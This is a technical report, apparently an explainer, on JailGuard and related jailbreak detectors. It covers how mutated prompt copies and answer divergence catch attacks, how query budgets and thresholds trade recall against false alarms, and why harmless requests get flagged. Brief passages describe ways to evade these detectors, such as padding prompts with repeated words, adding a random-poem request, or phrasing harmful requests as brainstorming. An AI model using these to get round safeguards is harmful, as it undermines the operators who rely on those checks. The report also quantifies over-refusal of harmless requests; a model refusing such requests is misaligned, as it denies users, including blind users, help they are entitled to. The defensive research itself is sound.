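2. Score each sentence by adding up the scores of its words, and pick the three highest.
3. Go through the prompt character by character and insert a mask string with a probability of 0.5%, or 2.5% inside the three chosen sentences.

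In a role-play prompt about an amoral chatbot called AIM, the name occurs 19 times, so the sentences that set up the character score highest. If the prompt has 1,000 characters and the chosen sentences contain 300 of them, the mutator inserts about 11 masks on average, compared with five under random insertion (our calculation). Ordinary requests seldom repeat words this often. Targeted insertion raised recall from 70.18% to 79.15% and left the FPR almost unchanged.

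An attacker who knows the method can pad the prompt with innocent text full of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 attacks. Detection fell from 84.0% to 82.5% with targeted insertion and from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement. Both still did better than their random counterparts, although 200 attacks are too few to be sure of differences of a few points.

Short inputs change very little at these rates. At 0.5% per character, about 72% of the copies of a 66-character question are unchanged (0.995^66). Any differences among the answers to these copies come from randomness in the target model's output, so a gentler mutator would not remove them.

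The image mutators differ less from one another. Used one at a time, they give an FPR between 16.0% (conversion to grayscale) and 22.8% (random changes of brightness and hue), and recall between 72.5% and 80.0%. Some, such as rotation, can change the correct answer to a question about the picture.

### Mixing mutators

Different mutators break different attacks, so JailGuard picks one at random for each variant. For text, it picks targeted insertion 52% of the time, punctuation insertion 24% and translation 24%, so a batch of eight usually has about four variants made by targeted insertion and two by each of the others. For images, it picks from the mixture of blur, rotation and posterization described earlier.

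To find these probabilities, Zhang and colleagues saved the answers from the single-mutator runs and used an optimisation program to assemble mixed batches from them. This let them score each candidate mixture without calling the model again. A builder who has logged answers for several mutators can do the same for another target model with little extra computation.

The benefit is clearest when the pool is compared with each of its members used alone. The averages in this table were calculated for this report and weight each member by its probability in the mixture.

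| | Recall, members alone (average) | Recall, mixture | FPR, members alone (average) | FPR, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.9% | 86.1% | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| Images | 76.5% | 88.3% | 18.2% | 20.7% |

Mixing mutation types raised recall by 9 to 12 points and the false positive rate by 1 to 2.5 points. Some of the recall gain may come from tuning on most of the same data, but a gain is plausible because one failed variant can be enough to expose an attack, and an attack that survives eight insertions of punctuation may not survive a translation.

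The rise in FPR has a similar cause. Suppose the model consistently gives one answer to copies of a harmless request with extra punctuation and a different answer to translated copies. The divergence would be low with either mutator alone, but a mixed batch contains both answers, and the divergence between them can exceed θ. On images, the mixture has a higher FPR than any of its three mutators alone.

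According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the mixture's errors are inputs that at least one mutator in the pool would have classified correctly on its own. If the detector could pick the right mutator for each input, accuracy would rise to 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images. By calculation, this would remove 975 of the 1,386 text errors and 153 of the 171 image errors.

These upper bounds are weak evidence that a better way of mixing the mutators exists. Reaching them would require picking the right mutator for each input, which requires knowing whether the input is an attack. Three unrelated detectors as accurate as the three text mutators would give at least one correct verdict on 99.5% of inputs, simply because there are three tries.

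The choice of mutations matters more than their exact probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues kept the pool of text mutations but drew their probabilities at random, accuracy fell to 82.97% and the FPR rose to 18.4%. When they kept the probabilities but switched the pool to random insertion, synonym replacement and random deletion, accuracy was 79.18% and the FPR was 24.0%. Recall stayed between 83% and 87% in both cases, so the worse mixtures increased false alarms more than missed attacks.

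### More variants, more of everything

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries, N, from 2 to 32 on a random sample of 1,000 texts and 200 image inputs. They did not use the full dataset because generating 32 answers per item would have taken billions of paid tokens. With the default mixture, recall rose from 66.25% at N = 2 to 100% at N = 32 on text, and from 60% to 100% on images. For most mutators, accuracy peaked at an N between 6 and 14 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues recommend N = 8, or 4 to 6 when resources are limited.

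The 100% recall on images may overstate the detector's true recall. If the sample has the same share of attacks as the full data, it contains only 80 attacks, and a detector that misses 3% of attacks would still catch all 80 in about one sample out of 11 (0.97^80 ≈ 0.09).

The experiment measures accuracy and recall, not the FPR. Since recall rises with N, the loss of accuracy must come from harmless inputs that are wrongly flagged. For example, if 60% of inputs are harmless and recall is 100%, an accuracy of 80% would mean an FPR of 33%.

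Zhang and colleagues give an example of a harmless input that crosses the threshold θ as the number of variants N grows. The input asks whether Antarctica is at the North or the South Pole. More than 70% of the variants got a plain sentence placing it at the South Pole. With more variants, a few answers gave the same content in very different words. One, for example, first explained what "the Arctic" means. The largest divergence was then 0.11, more than five times θ.

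In a simple model, each variant of a harmless input independently has a 2% chance of drawing an answer different enough to trigger the detector. The chance of at least one such answer among N variants is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 7.8% at N = 4, 14.9% at N = 8 and 47.6% at N = 32. The first few variants add the most recall, but each additional variant up to N = 32 raises this chance by one to two percentage points.

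Some harmless questions almost never get a stray answer and some nearly always do, so the real FPR should grow more slowly with N than in the model. Attacks also vary. If every text attack were equally likely to break, a recall of 66.25% at N = 2 would mean that each variant had a 42% chance of breaking it, and recall at N = 8 would be about 99%. The measured recall at N = 8 on the full text data was 86.10%. Many of the attacks missed at N = 2 must therefore be much harder to break than average, so catching them takes many more variants.

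### One outlier or a majority

The growth in false alarms comes from a rule that flags an input if a single answer deviates. SmoothLLM's majority vote behaves differently. Robey and colleagues compute its chance of stopping an attack as the probability that at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model. The same binomial formula applies to harmless inputs. This table uses it to compare both rules, for inputs whose variants deviate independently 2%, 30% or 70% of the time:

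| Input | Rule | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (2% deviate) | One outlier | 7.8% | 14.9% | 47.6% |
| Harmless (2% deviate) | At least half | 0.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Sturdy attack (30% deviate) | One outlier | 76.0% | 94.2% | above 99.9% |
| Sturdy attack (30% deviate) | At least half | 34.8% | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| Fragile attack (70% deviate) | One outlier | 99.2% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
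| Fragile attack (70% deviate) | At least half | 91.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% |

A majority vote almost never flags the harmless input, but more queries make it worse at catching the sturdy attack, because a larger sample shows more reliably that most variants still work. More queries help only if a mutation breaks the attack more than half the time. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for voting defenses in general. For any desired probability of success, the defense reaches it if the chance that a perturbed copy gets a refusal exceeds a certain level, and a larger N lowers that level.

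A builder can also choose a rule between these extremes. Requiring two outliers among eight answers would flag the harmless input in the table 1.0% of the time, down from 14.9%, and would still catch 74.5% of the sturdy attacks (calculated figures). The alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tested do not include a rule of this kind. It would miss attacks that break only rarely, but it could be the better compromise for a service with few attacks and many users.

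### A threshold fits only one budget

JailGuard's score also changes with N, even when the similarities between answers stay the same. In the earlier example, one answer had a similarity of 0.60 to each of the others, which had a similarity of 0.95 to one another. The largest divergence was 0.060 at N = 8 and 0.099 at N = 4.

At N = 32, an ordinary answer's row in the similarity table adds up to 30.10, and the odd answer's row adds up to 19.60. The three parts of the divergence are −0.003, −0.028 and +0.048, which add up to 0.017. This is below the text threshold of 0.02, so JailGuard would let the input through.

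| N | Largest divergence, odd answer at 0.60 | Result at θ = 0.02 | Similarity at which one odd answer reaches 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.099 | flagged | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.060 | flagged | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.017 | let through | 0.58 |

This happens because each row is rescaled to add up to 1. An odd answer stands out mainly because it resembles itself and no other answer, and that one entry has little weight in a row of 32. When half the answers are refusals and half are harmful, the score drops only slightly, from 0.110 at N = 8 to 0.105 at N = 32 with the same similarities.

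This reduces the effect of stray answers at large N. In the model above, a harmless input has a 47.6% chance of at least one stray among 32 variants. A single stray with a similarity of 0.60 to the rest no longer triggers the detector. Two such strays that resemble each other score 0.031 and trigger it. The chance of two or more strays is 13.4%. Strays further from the other answers, as in the Antarctica example, still trigger it.

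Zhang and colleagues do not describe setting a new threshold for each N in the budget experiment, and the default of 0.02 is for N = 8. Accuracy may therefore peak between N = 6 and N = 14 partly because the threshold suits that range. Tuning the threshold for each N might reduce the accuracy lost by using only 4 variants and improve accuracy at N = 20.

Builders should therefore choose N first, then set θ using that many variants. An operator who cuts N from eight to four to save money but keeps θ at 0.02 makes the detector more sensitive to each odd answer. To keep the cutoff for a single odd answer at a similarity of 0.73, θ would have to rise to about 0.034 at N = 4 and fall to about 0.006 at N = 32. These values hold only for the similarities in this example, so they show the size of the correction but do not replace calibration on real answers.

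### Budgets of earlier defenses

Earlier defenses used from two to more than a hundred queries. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM mainly with 2 to 10 copies and consider 20 or fewer typical. With two copies and 10% of the characters changed, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 98% to between 14% and 40% on Vicuna, depending on the kind of change, and from 52% to between 3% and 11% on Llama 2. With swapped characters and more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both models.

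They also found that strong mutations can backfire when N is small. With 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Common automatic judges count this reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. In a detector that compares answers, the same reply to one copy of a harmless question would look like an outlier.

Other defenses from this period also sent several copies of the request and followed the majority. RA-LLM, from *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023), deletes random parts of the request and accepts it only if the model answers the original and most of the shortened copies without refusing. SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, rewrites the request N times, has a judge classify each answer, and returns one of the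 answers that agree with the majority.

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) has the largest query budget. Its detector first collects ten answers to the unaltered request and rejects the request if more than half contain refusal phrases. Otherwise, it makes ten altered versions by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the request's words inside the model, and collects ten answers to each, for a total of 110 queries. It rejects the request if the share of refusals changes sharply under this noise. On Vicuna, it caught 74.3% of attacks, averaged over six types, at an FPR of 3.4%, while SmoothLLM with 110 copies caught 41.3% with no false positives.

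Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of increasing the number of queries from 10 to 40. They started with five answers each for the original and one noisy version. Using more noisy versions raised recall by 13.7 points, while collecting more answers for the same two versions raised it by 2.6 points. JailGuard's practice of asking for only one answer per variant fits this result, although the two detectors measure different things.

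### Stopping early

Gradient Cuff stops after ten queries if its first stage rejects the request, but harmless requests go through all 110. JailGuard would also save little on harmless inputs if it sent its variants one at a time and stopped at the first outlier. If each variant had a 2% chance of producing a stray answer on a harmless input and a 30% chance of breaking an attack, JailGuard would send an average of 3.1 variants for an attack and 7.5 for a harmless input (arithmetic). Since most inputs are harmless, the overall average would stay close to the full eight. A large saving would require a way to stop early when the answers look normal.

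Sequential testing can determine how many queries to send for each input. The detector updates the odds that the input is a jailbreak after each answer, and stops once they clearly enough favour either a jailbreak or a benign input. The best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, requires an assumption about how often jailbreaks and benign inputs produce each kind of answer.

Suppose the detector records only whether each answer is a refusal, and the model refuses 2% of the variants of harmless requests and 50% of the variants of attacks. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the input is an attack by 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and each non-refusal multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.98 = 0.51. The odds start at 1, and the operator blocks an input if they reach 10 or more and lets it through if they fall to 0.1 or less.

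- If the first answer is a refusal, the odds are 25 and the detector blocks the input after one query.
- If the first four answers are not refusals, the odds are 0.51⁴ = 0.07 and the input passes after four queries.
- If the first refusal comes third, the odds are 0.51² · 25 = 6.5. The detector continues until it sees another refusal, which normally settles the matter, or until seven more ordinary answers bring the odds below 0.1.

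A harmless request would take about four queries on average instead of eight. The detector would block around 4% of harmless requests and miss around 6% of attacks. But these figures depend heavily on attacks breaking on half of their variants. An attack that breaks on only 10% of its variants would be caught about a quarter of the time. A detector that always sends eight queries and blocks after a single refusal would catch that attack 57% of the time, but it would also block 14.9% of harmless requests.

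Most recent work on stopping early is about self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, applied the sequential probability ratio test to it. They report accuracy comparable to that of the usual 40 to 64 answers per question, at a substantially lower cost. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) obtains one answer by reasoning in words and another by writing a program, then uses a Bayesian rule to decide whether their agreement is enough to stop. The stopping rule in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the model's probabilities for all possible answers instead of only the answer it gave, so each sample carries more information.

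A test designed for a fixed number of samples will be wrong more often than stated if it is applied after every answer, because each check adds another chance of a false result. For self-consistency, *CITE* (2026) addresses this with a test for the most common answer that keeps its stated error rate no matter when sampling stops.

These savings probably won't fully carry over to jailbreak detection. Four matching answers are good evidence of the most common answer but provide little evidence about rare deviations. If 5% of an input's variants deviate, the first four answers will still agree 81% of the time.

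No published detector that compares answers to mutated copies of a query seems to use a sequential test, but sequential methods have been applied to another kind of jailbreak detector. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that examine the input, includes monitors that estimate the probability of harmful intent at each step of a conversation or task as the context grows. The published design for these monitors did not specify how to combine the evidence across steps, so the auditors used a rule called CUSUM. It keeps a running total that rises with evidence of harm and falls with evidence against it, never below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. For a given rate of false alarms, this keeps the worst-case delay before an alarm close to the minimum.

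Adapting JailGuard would take some care, because its score depends on pairs of answers and changes with their number. An odd answer with a similarity of 0.75 to the rest scores above 0.02 among four answers but only 0.017 among eight, so a detector with a threshold of 0.02 would block the input if it stopped at four answers but let it through if it went on to eight. A builder could send four variants, let the input through if the score is very low, block it if the score is very high, and send four more only if the score is in between. This requires two thresholds for four answers and one for eight, set together on harmless inputs so that the two checks combined do not raise more false alarms than the operator allows.

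## Why harmless inputs get flagged

At its default settings, JailGuard flags 830 of the 6,000 harmless texts in its test data and 124 of the 600 harmless image inputs. Zhang and colleagues mainly blame open-ended requests, such as "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram", which get a different answer every time. They also mention harmless requests that sound harmful, some of which the model refuses only some of the time.

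The paper's error counts suggest a wider mix of causes. On the text data, 411 of the default mixture's errors are inputs that all three mutators in the pool also get wrong on their own. Some of these are missed attacks, but even if all were false alarms, requests whose answers vary under every mutator would explain no more than half of the 830 text false alarms. On images, all three mutators get only 18 of the mixture's errors wrong, so at least 106 of the 124 false alarms are inputs that at least one mutator would have let through on its own.

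### Requests with many good answers

A language model writes its answer piece by piece and normally draws each piece at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. When asked for the capital of France, it puts nearly all the probability on one word, but when asked for group names, it spreads the probability over hundreds of names. Each name it writes also changes the probabilities for the next, so two runs of the same request for names soon produce different lists.

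Mutation causes little of the difference between the lists. Random insertion leaves about six of eight copies of a 51-character request unchanged, yet the lists still differ. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.60, the divergence score is 0.039, almost twice the text threshold.

Requests for slogans, gift ideas or the opening of a story have the same problem. The false positive rate of 13.8% depends on how many such requests the test data contain, and a brainstorming tool would probably have a much higher rate than a service that answers questions about train times. Questions with one right answer can also cause false alarms if the wording of the answers varies enough, as with the question about Antarctica.

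### Images whose correct answer changes

Some mutations change the right answer. JailGuard's rotation mutator turns the picture by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees and crops whatever no longer fits the frame. Each variant has a 34% chance of being a rotated copy, which works out to 96% of batches containing at least one and about 77% containing one turned by more than 90 degrees. If the user asks which way an arrow points, a model that sees well will report a different direction for a copy turned that far, and the detector will flag the input because the model's correct answers differ.

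Cropping can remove the last digits of a phone number, blur can make small print illegible, and grayscale conversion removes the colour of a shirt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that flips and rotation can considerably change an image's meaning, but include them because some attacks depend on text at a particular position and angle. Flipping or rotating the image disrupts that text, but it disrupts harmless text, such as the label on a medicine bottle, just as much.

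On JailGuard's own image data, rotation used alone has a false positive rate of 17.8%, the second lowest of the ten image mutators (calculated from the published precision and recall). Many of the questions in those data probably ask for a general description, which should change little when the image is rotated.

The re-test of JailGuard in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* included 1,000 harmless items, 450 of them from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people. The paper reports that rotating these photographs caused many false alarms because rotation can change the model's answer.

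Rotation cannot explain all the false positives, however. On Qwen2.5-VL, JailGuard flagged 519 of the 1,000 harmless items (51.9%). The harmless set had 450 VizWiz photographs and 550 texts, so even if JailGuard flagged every photograph, it also flagged at least 69 texts, which have no picture to rotate.

### Photographs the model cannot read

In one VizWiz example, the user asks the model to read a blurry photograph of a CAPTCHA, the distorted characters that a website displays to keep out automated programs. Qwen2.5-VL read it once as "takrth 1863", once as "lartc 1863" and once as "anrth 1863". The digits were the same each time but the letters differed, and JailGuard flagged the request as a jailbreak.

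A sharp photograph supports one reading, but with a blurry one the model gives several strings similar probabilities. It could answer that the letters are illegible, but here it picked a string each time and reported it as fact. The default mixture also blurs 45% of the copies, which makes the letters even harder to read.

The re-test suggests that, in such cases, either rotation makes the model's guesses vary or the model's reading of an ambiguous picture is unstable even without rotation. Sending the same photograph eight times unaltered would show which is right. If the readings still differ, no choice of mutator can prevent the false alarm.

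### Why short answers score higher

Because a response vector averages over the words, a single different word changes it much more in a short answer than in a long one. To see how much, suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth differs from them in one word. Suppose also that all word vectors have the same length and that any two different words have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The divergence score then depends only on the number of words:

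| Length of the answers | Similarity of the odd answer to the others | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 words | 0.73 | 0.023 |
| 3 words | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| 8 words | 0.97 | 0.0002 |

If the model answers "yes" seven times and "no" once, the score is far above both thresholds. The same contradiction within paragraph-long answers would barely change the score. An operator who tells the model to answer briefly can therefore raise the false positive rate without changing the detector.

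The re-test paper attributes the CAPTCHA example's high score to its short responses, but by this calculation their length is only part of the explanation. The three published answers have eight words each and are nearly identical apart from the CAPTCHA letters. A made-up string such as "takrth" probably has no entry in the fixed word table, in which case it would add nothing to the mean. The five answers omitted from the example may have differed more.

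### Instability as a sign of weak evidence

Prakash and colleagues used HalluPrism, their tool for diagnosing errors, to measure how common such instability is without an attacker. They collected 58,440 answers from four vision-language models on four benchmarks, including VizWiz. The benchmarks test for hallucination, spatial reasoning and unanswerable questions, not for attacks. The team altered each picture in the four ways described earlier. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause any differences between answers.

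On a subset of 10,540 answers, they repeated this with weaker and stronger alterations. The weak ones changed the answer 17.4% of the time, the default ones 26.3% and the strong ones 34.2%. If each of eight variants independently had a 17.4% chance of changing the answer, 78% of batches would contain at least one changed answer. The true share is lower because the changes cluster on difficult pictures, and many changes would be too small to cross θ. Still, ordinary use would produce a lot of the instability that such a detector treats as evidence of an attack. Sensitivity to the altered pictures was highest on VizWiz, at 0.19 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

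This instability helps identify errors. On VizWiz, a classifier for recognising failures reached an AUROC of 0.707 using only the model's confidence, and 0.817 using HalluPrism's three scores instead. Unstable answers are often wrong, typically because the picture does not contain what the question asks for.

It does not identify the cause, though. When Prakash and colleagues corrupted the visual evidence, the score for visual sensitivity reacted more than the other two scores in 11 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They also had three people label the reason for failure in 200 examples, and the labelers agreed only weakly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). This supports the earlier point that the size of a change alone cannot identify an attack.

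How the answer changes is more informative than how much it changes. When a mutation breaks a jailbreak, the model usually switches from harmful content to a refusal. If the input is an unclear photograph, mutations can switch the model from one reading to another, and both are ordinary answers. JailGuard's score measures only how far apart the answers are, not whether one is a refusal.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

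Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful, causes false alarms when it is inconsistent. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program. If the model answers all eight copies of it, the answers are similar and the detector lets the question through. If the model refuses one copy, perhaps because a mutator damaged the word "Python", the batch contains a refusal among ordinary answers, the same pattern that a broken attack produces.

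The detector can turn a small refusal rate into a larger false positive rate. If the model refuses each copy of a harmless query independently with the same probability, and one refusal among ordinary answers always pushes the divergence above θ, then the detector flags every batch of eight that contains a refusal. This includes batches with no ordinary answers, which the all-refusals rule catches. The last column shows a detector that flags the input if at least five of the eight answers are refusals.

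| Chance that the model refuses one copy | Flagged by divergence | Flagged by majority of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | below 0.1% |
| 5% | 33.7% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 57.0% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 36.3% |

Without a detector, a request with a 10% chance of refusal gets an answer 90% of the time. With the divergence check, it is blocked more than half the time. This estimate assumes that refusals are independent, but a model that refuses one copy is more likely to refuse the next, so the actual increase in blocking is smaller.

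Whether a harmless request gets flagged depends on how likely the model is to refuse it, not on how alarming it sounds. The request for a fake chat window passed JailGuard because the model kept answering it. Requests that the model refuses every time cause little harm, as explained earlier.

### Noise without any mutation

Answers can differ even if the detector leaves the input unchanged. Most of this variation comes from random sampling, which an operator can switch off by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable next word. Hosted models can still return different answers to identical requests, because computers round the result of every calculation, and doing the calculations in a different order can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

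A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. This affects the output only when two candidate words are almost tied. The rounding then determines which word the model writes, and all the text after it can differ.

Long answers have more chances to diverge in this way. If one word in a thousand changes because of a near tie, a 300-word answer differs 26% of the time and a five-word answer 0.5% of the time. Averaging partly offsets this, because a long answer that changes only near the end keeps almost the same response vector. Short answers rarely change, but a change can raise the score sharply.

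*JailGuard* compares many mutators but gives no result for eight unaltered copies, so it is unclear how much of the detector's FPR comes from noise. To estimate this, a builder can send a few hundred harmless requests to the target model eight times each, without mutation. The share that scores at or above θ is roughly the lowest FPR that gentler mutations can achieve. With 500 requests, the test takes 4,000 calls and is run once per target model.

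### Who gets blocked

These causes combine for blind and low-vision users. Someone who cannot see a photograph has trouble checking whether a label is in focus, upright and inside the frame. These users often ask about a word, number or colour, so the answers are short and depend on details that mutations destroy. Reading the label may also be their only reason for using the service, so a block harms them more than it harms someone who can read the label themselves.

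An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose 5% of a service's harmless photographs come from blind users, and the detector flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall rate is 12.5%, which is lower than JailGuard's published 20.7% on images. Builders should calculate the rate separately for each group of users, or at least for each type of input, such as unclear photographs.

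People who ask about drugs, abuse or computer security for legitimate reasons also risk being flagged, because models are more likely to refuse such requests some of the time. People who use a model for ideas or fiction face the same risk because their requests are open-ended.

If the model reads the dose on an unclear photograph of a medicine label differently each time, passing on one of the readings would be dangerous, so the detector should withhold the answer even though the photograph is not an attack. Telling the user that the photograph is hard to read and asking for another one would help them much more than a warning about a security violation. This message requires no further model calls and would reveal little to an attacker.

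### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to measure how much the answers vary naturally and subtract that. The detector sends a second batch of unaltered copies, scores it the same way, and flags the input only if the altered batch scores clearly higher. For the Telegram request, both batches would score about 0.039, so the difference would be near zero. For an attack that fails on one variant, the altered batch might score 0.060 and the unaltered one almost zero. This would help with open-ended requests, noise, and photographs that the model reads differently even when they are unaltered. It would not help with the rotated arrow, because the model answers the unaltered copies consistently.

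A second batch of eight unaltered copies doubles the number of model calls, but the detector needs it only for inputs that the first batch would flag. At JailGuard's published false positive rates, it would add an average of 1.1 calls per harmless text input and 1.7 per harmless image input. The main weakness is that an attacker could add a request for a random poem to the prompt, which would make the answers to the unaltered copies vary more and hide the effect of the mutations. Attacks that work only some of the time would also be harder to detect. No one seems to have tested comparing unaltered and mutated copies with JailGuard's score. Gradient Cuff, described earlier, compares unaltered with altered requests, but only by how often the model refuses.

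Fixing the sampling seed, the number that determines the random draws, adds no calls and should give identical copies identical answers, apart from rounding. But it could raise the Telegram request's score. Six unaltered copies would get the same list, and the two altered ones might each get a different list. If these two lists have a similarity of 0.60 to each other and to the rest, the score rises from 0.039 to 0.070, because a few odd answers raise JailGuard's score more than general disagreement does. A fixed seed is certain to remove the problem only if all eight copies are unaltered, which has a 13% chance.

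Setting the temperature to 0 has the same limitation, as the changed answers in HalluPrism's test show. It also checks the model under different conditions than when it answers the user. JailGuard's text data include attacks that work by changing the model's sampling settings, and a check at temperature 0 could miss them.

A builder can also drop the mutations that change the answer. This adds no model calls, but which mutations are safe depends on the question. Rotation is fine for "describe this picture" but bad for reading a label, and grayscale is fine for reading the label but hides the colour of a shirt. The re-test attributes false alarms to rotation but gives only one JailGuard result per model, so the gain from leaving rotation out is unknown.

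Some evidence suggests that gentler mutations would lose little information. When Prakash and colleagues weakened their alterations, the share of changed answers fell by about half, but the scores distinguished types of failure equally well (an AUROC of 0.785, against 0.783 with the strong alterations). Removing any one of the four alterations made almost no difference. However, they were diagnosing errors, and disrupting a jailbreak may take stronger mutations.

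Zhang and colleagues propose using a separate AI model to filter out open-ended requests and requests that only seem harmful, but leave this for future work. The filter would add one short classification per input. If all 411 text errors that occur with every mutator were false alarms and the filter removed them all, the FPR would fall from 13.8% to 7.0%. The actual drop could be smaller, because some of those errors are missed attacks, or larger, because the filter might also remove requests whose answers vary only some of the time.

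Attackers could exploit this filter, because almost any harmful request can be phrased as brainstorming. JailGuard already misses one natural-sounding example, the smuggling question from the supposed story writer. Requests that the filter sets aside would therefore need another check.

The last option is to compare only whether each answer is a refusal. This ignores differences between lists of names, readings of a CAPTCHA or directions of an arrow, and it needs no extra calls. In the majority-vote test described earlier, it cut false alarms to about a third but also halved recall, partly because hijacking attacks seldom end in a refusal. Flagging any batch that mixes refusals with ordinary answers should catch more jailbreaks than the vote, but every query in the batch would again be another chance for an over-refusal to cause a false alarm.

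An operator could use refusal status for inputs where answers naturally vary most, such as users' photographs and open-ended requests, and keep the divergence score for text from web pages or documents, where hijacking is the main worry. The detector would then be more likely to miss instructions hidden in a photograph.

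## Setting the threshold

Once the mutators and the query budget are fixed, the threshold θ is the only remaining setting that affects how many harmless inputs the detector flags. Changing θ does not change the number of model calls. Choosing a good value requires data from the service that will use the detector.

### How JailGuard got 0.02 and 0.025

Zhang and colleagues used a random 70% of their data as a development set. They ran each mutator and the default mixture on it and computed accuracy, recall and precision for values of the threshold θ from 0.001 to 1. As θ rose, accuracy climbed steeply and then fell slowly. Text mutators usually did best with θ between 0.01 and 0.05, and image mutators between 0.01 and 0.03. They chose 0.02 for all text mutators and 0.025 for all image mutators.

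For most text mutators, accuracy stayed around 80% as the threshold θ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, but the mix of missed attacks and false positives can change a lot while accuracy stays flat. With two attacks for every three harmless inputs, a detector with 86% recall and a 24% FPR has 80% accuracy, and so does one with 57.5% recall and a 5% FPR. Raising θ moves the detector from the first kind of result towards the second, which an operator with many users and few attackers might much prefer.

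Some image mutators behaved differently. With random masking, which puts a small black patch on the picture, accuracy dropped sharply as θ rose and then recovered. Zhang and colleagues explain that many attacks but few harmless inputs had divergences in the range where accuracy dropped. The recovery implies that harmless inputs outnumbered attacks in the range just above it. Since a higher divergence did not always make an attack more likely, no single threshold can separate the two groups well here. Flagging only a band of divergences would fit these data better, but with 400 attacks the better fit could easily be due to chance.

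The published accuracies include the 70% of the data used for tuning. If the detector were four points less accurate on the other 30% than on the tuning data, the published figure would be 2.8 points higher than the accuracy on unseen inputs. The true gap is probably smaller, at least for text. For images, testing only on the unused 30% would have been imprecise, because it contains about 180 harmless inputs, and an FPR of 20.7% measured on those would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

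The unused 30% also comes from the same attack methods and public collections as the rest, so even a clean split would show little about the harmless requests a particular service receives.

### The most accurate threshold depends on the mix

Lowering θ catches more attacks and flags more harmless inputs. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it improves only while newly caught attacks outnumber newly flagged harmless inputs. In JailGuard's data, a one-percentage-point change in FPR affects 1.5 times as many inputs as a one-point change in recall. In traffic where one input in 1,000 is an attack, it would affect 999 times as many, so the most accurate threshold would be far higher than 0.02.

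Suppose JailGuard runs there with its published settings on 100,000 image inputs, of which 100 are attacks. At a recall of 88.25%, it would catch about 88 of the attacks. At an FPR of 20.7%, it would also flag more than 20,600 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. About one in 235 flagged inputs would be an attack, a precision of about 0.4%. The table gives the precision at other base rates, assuming that recall and FPR stay the same.

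| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision, text | Precision, images |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (JailGuard's data) | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| 10% | 40.9% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

At the lowest base rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%, with the same recall, for half of the flagged images to be attacks.

Maximising accuracy at the true base rate also doesn't solve the problem, because a program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate on this traffic, while JailGuard's image settings would be 79.3% accurate. The operator has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If a missed attack is c times as bad, lowering θ is worthwhile as long as c times the number of newly caught attacks exceeds the number of newly flagged harmless inputs.

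JailGuard's thresholds are roughly the most accurate ones for a mix of 1 attack to 1.5 harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, they are the right choice only if c is about 666 (999 / 1.5), meaning that a missed attack is as bad as 666 blocked harmless requests. That ratio may be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it's hard to defend for a shop's customer service chatbot.

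### Fixing the false positive rate first

Few operators can name a value for c, and few know their base rate. It is easier to decide what share of harmless requests the service can afford to flag, and to derive θ from that:

1. Choose a tolerable FPR, for example 1%.
2. Collect harmless inputs from the service's own traffic.
3. Run the complete detector on them, with the mutators, query budget and model settings it will have in use, and record each divergence score.
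4. Sort the scores and put θ at the point where no more than the chosen share is at or above it.
5. Run the detector on a set of attacks that work on the target model, and read off the recall at this θ.
6. Check the FPR on harmless inputs that played no part in the first five steps.

With 1,000 harmless inputs and a 1% limit on false positives, the operator sets θ just above the eleventh-highest score, which flags ten inputs. The operator needs no attacks until the fifth step and never needs the base rate. If recall is too low, the operator can accept more false positives or look for a better detector.

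Gradient Cuff, which compares refusal rates under noise, is an early example of setting the threshold from a target false positive rate (FPR). Hu and colleagues let the user specify an FPR, such as 5%, and choose the threshold so that the total refusal rate on a set of harmless queries does not exceed it. The total includes queries that Gradient Cuff's first stage rejects before the threshold applies. With a 5% limit, if the first stage rejected 2% of harmless queries, the second could reject only another 3%.

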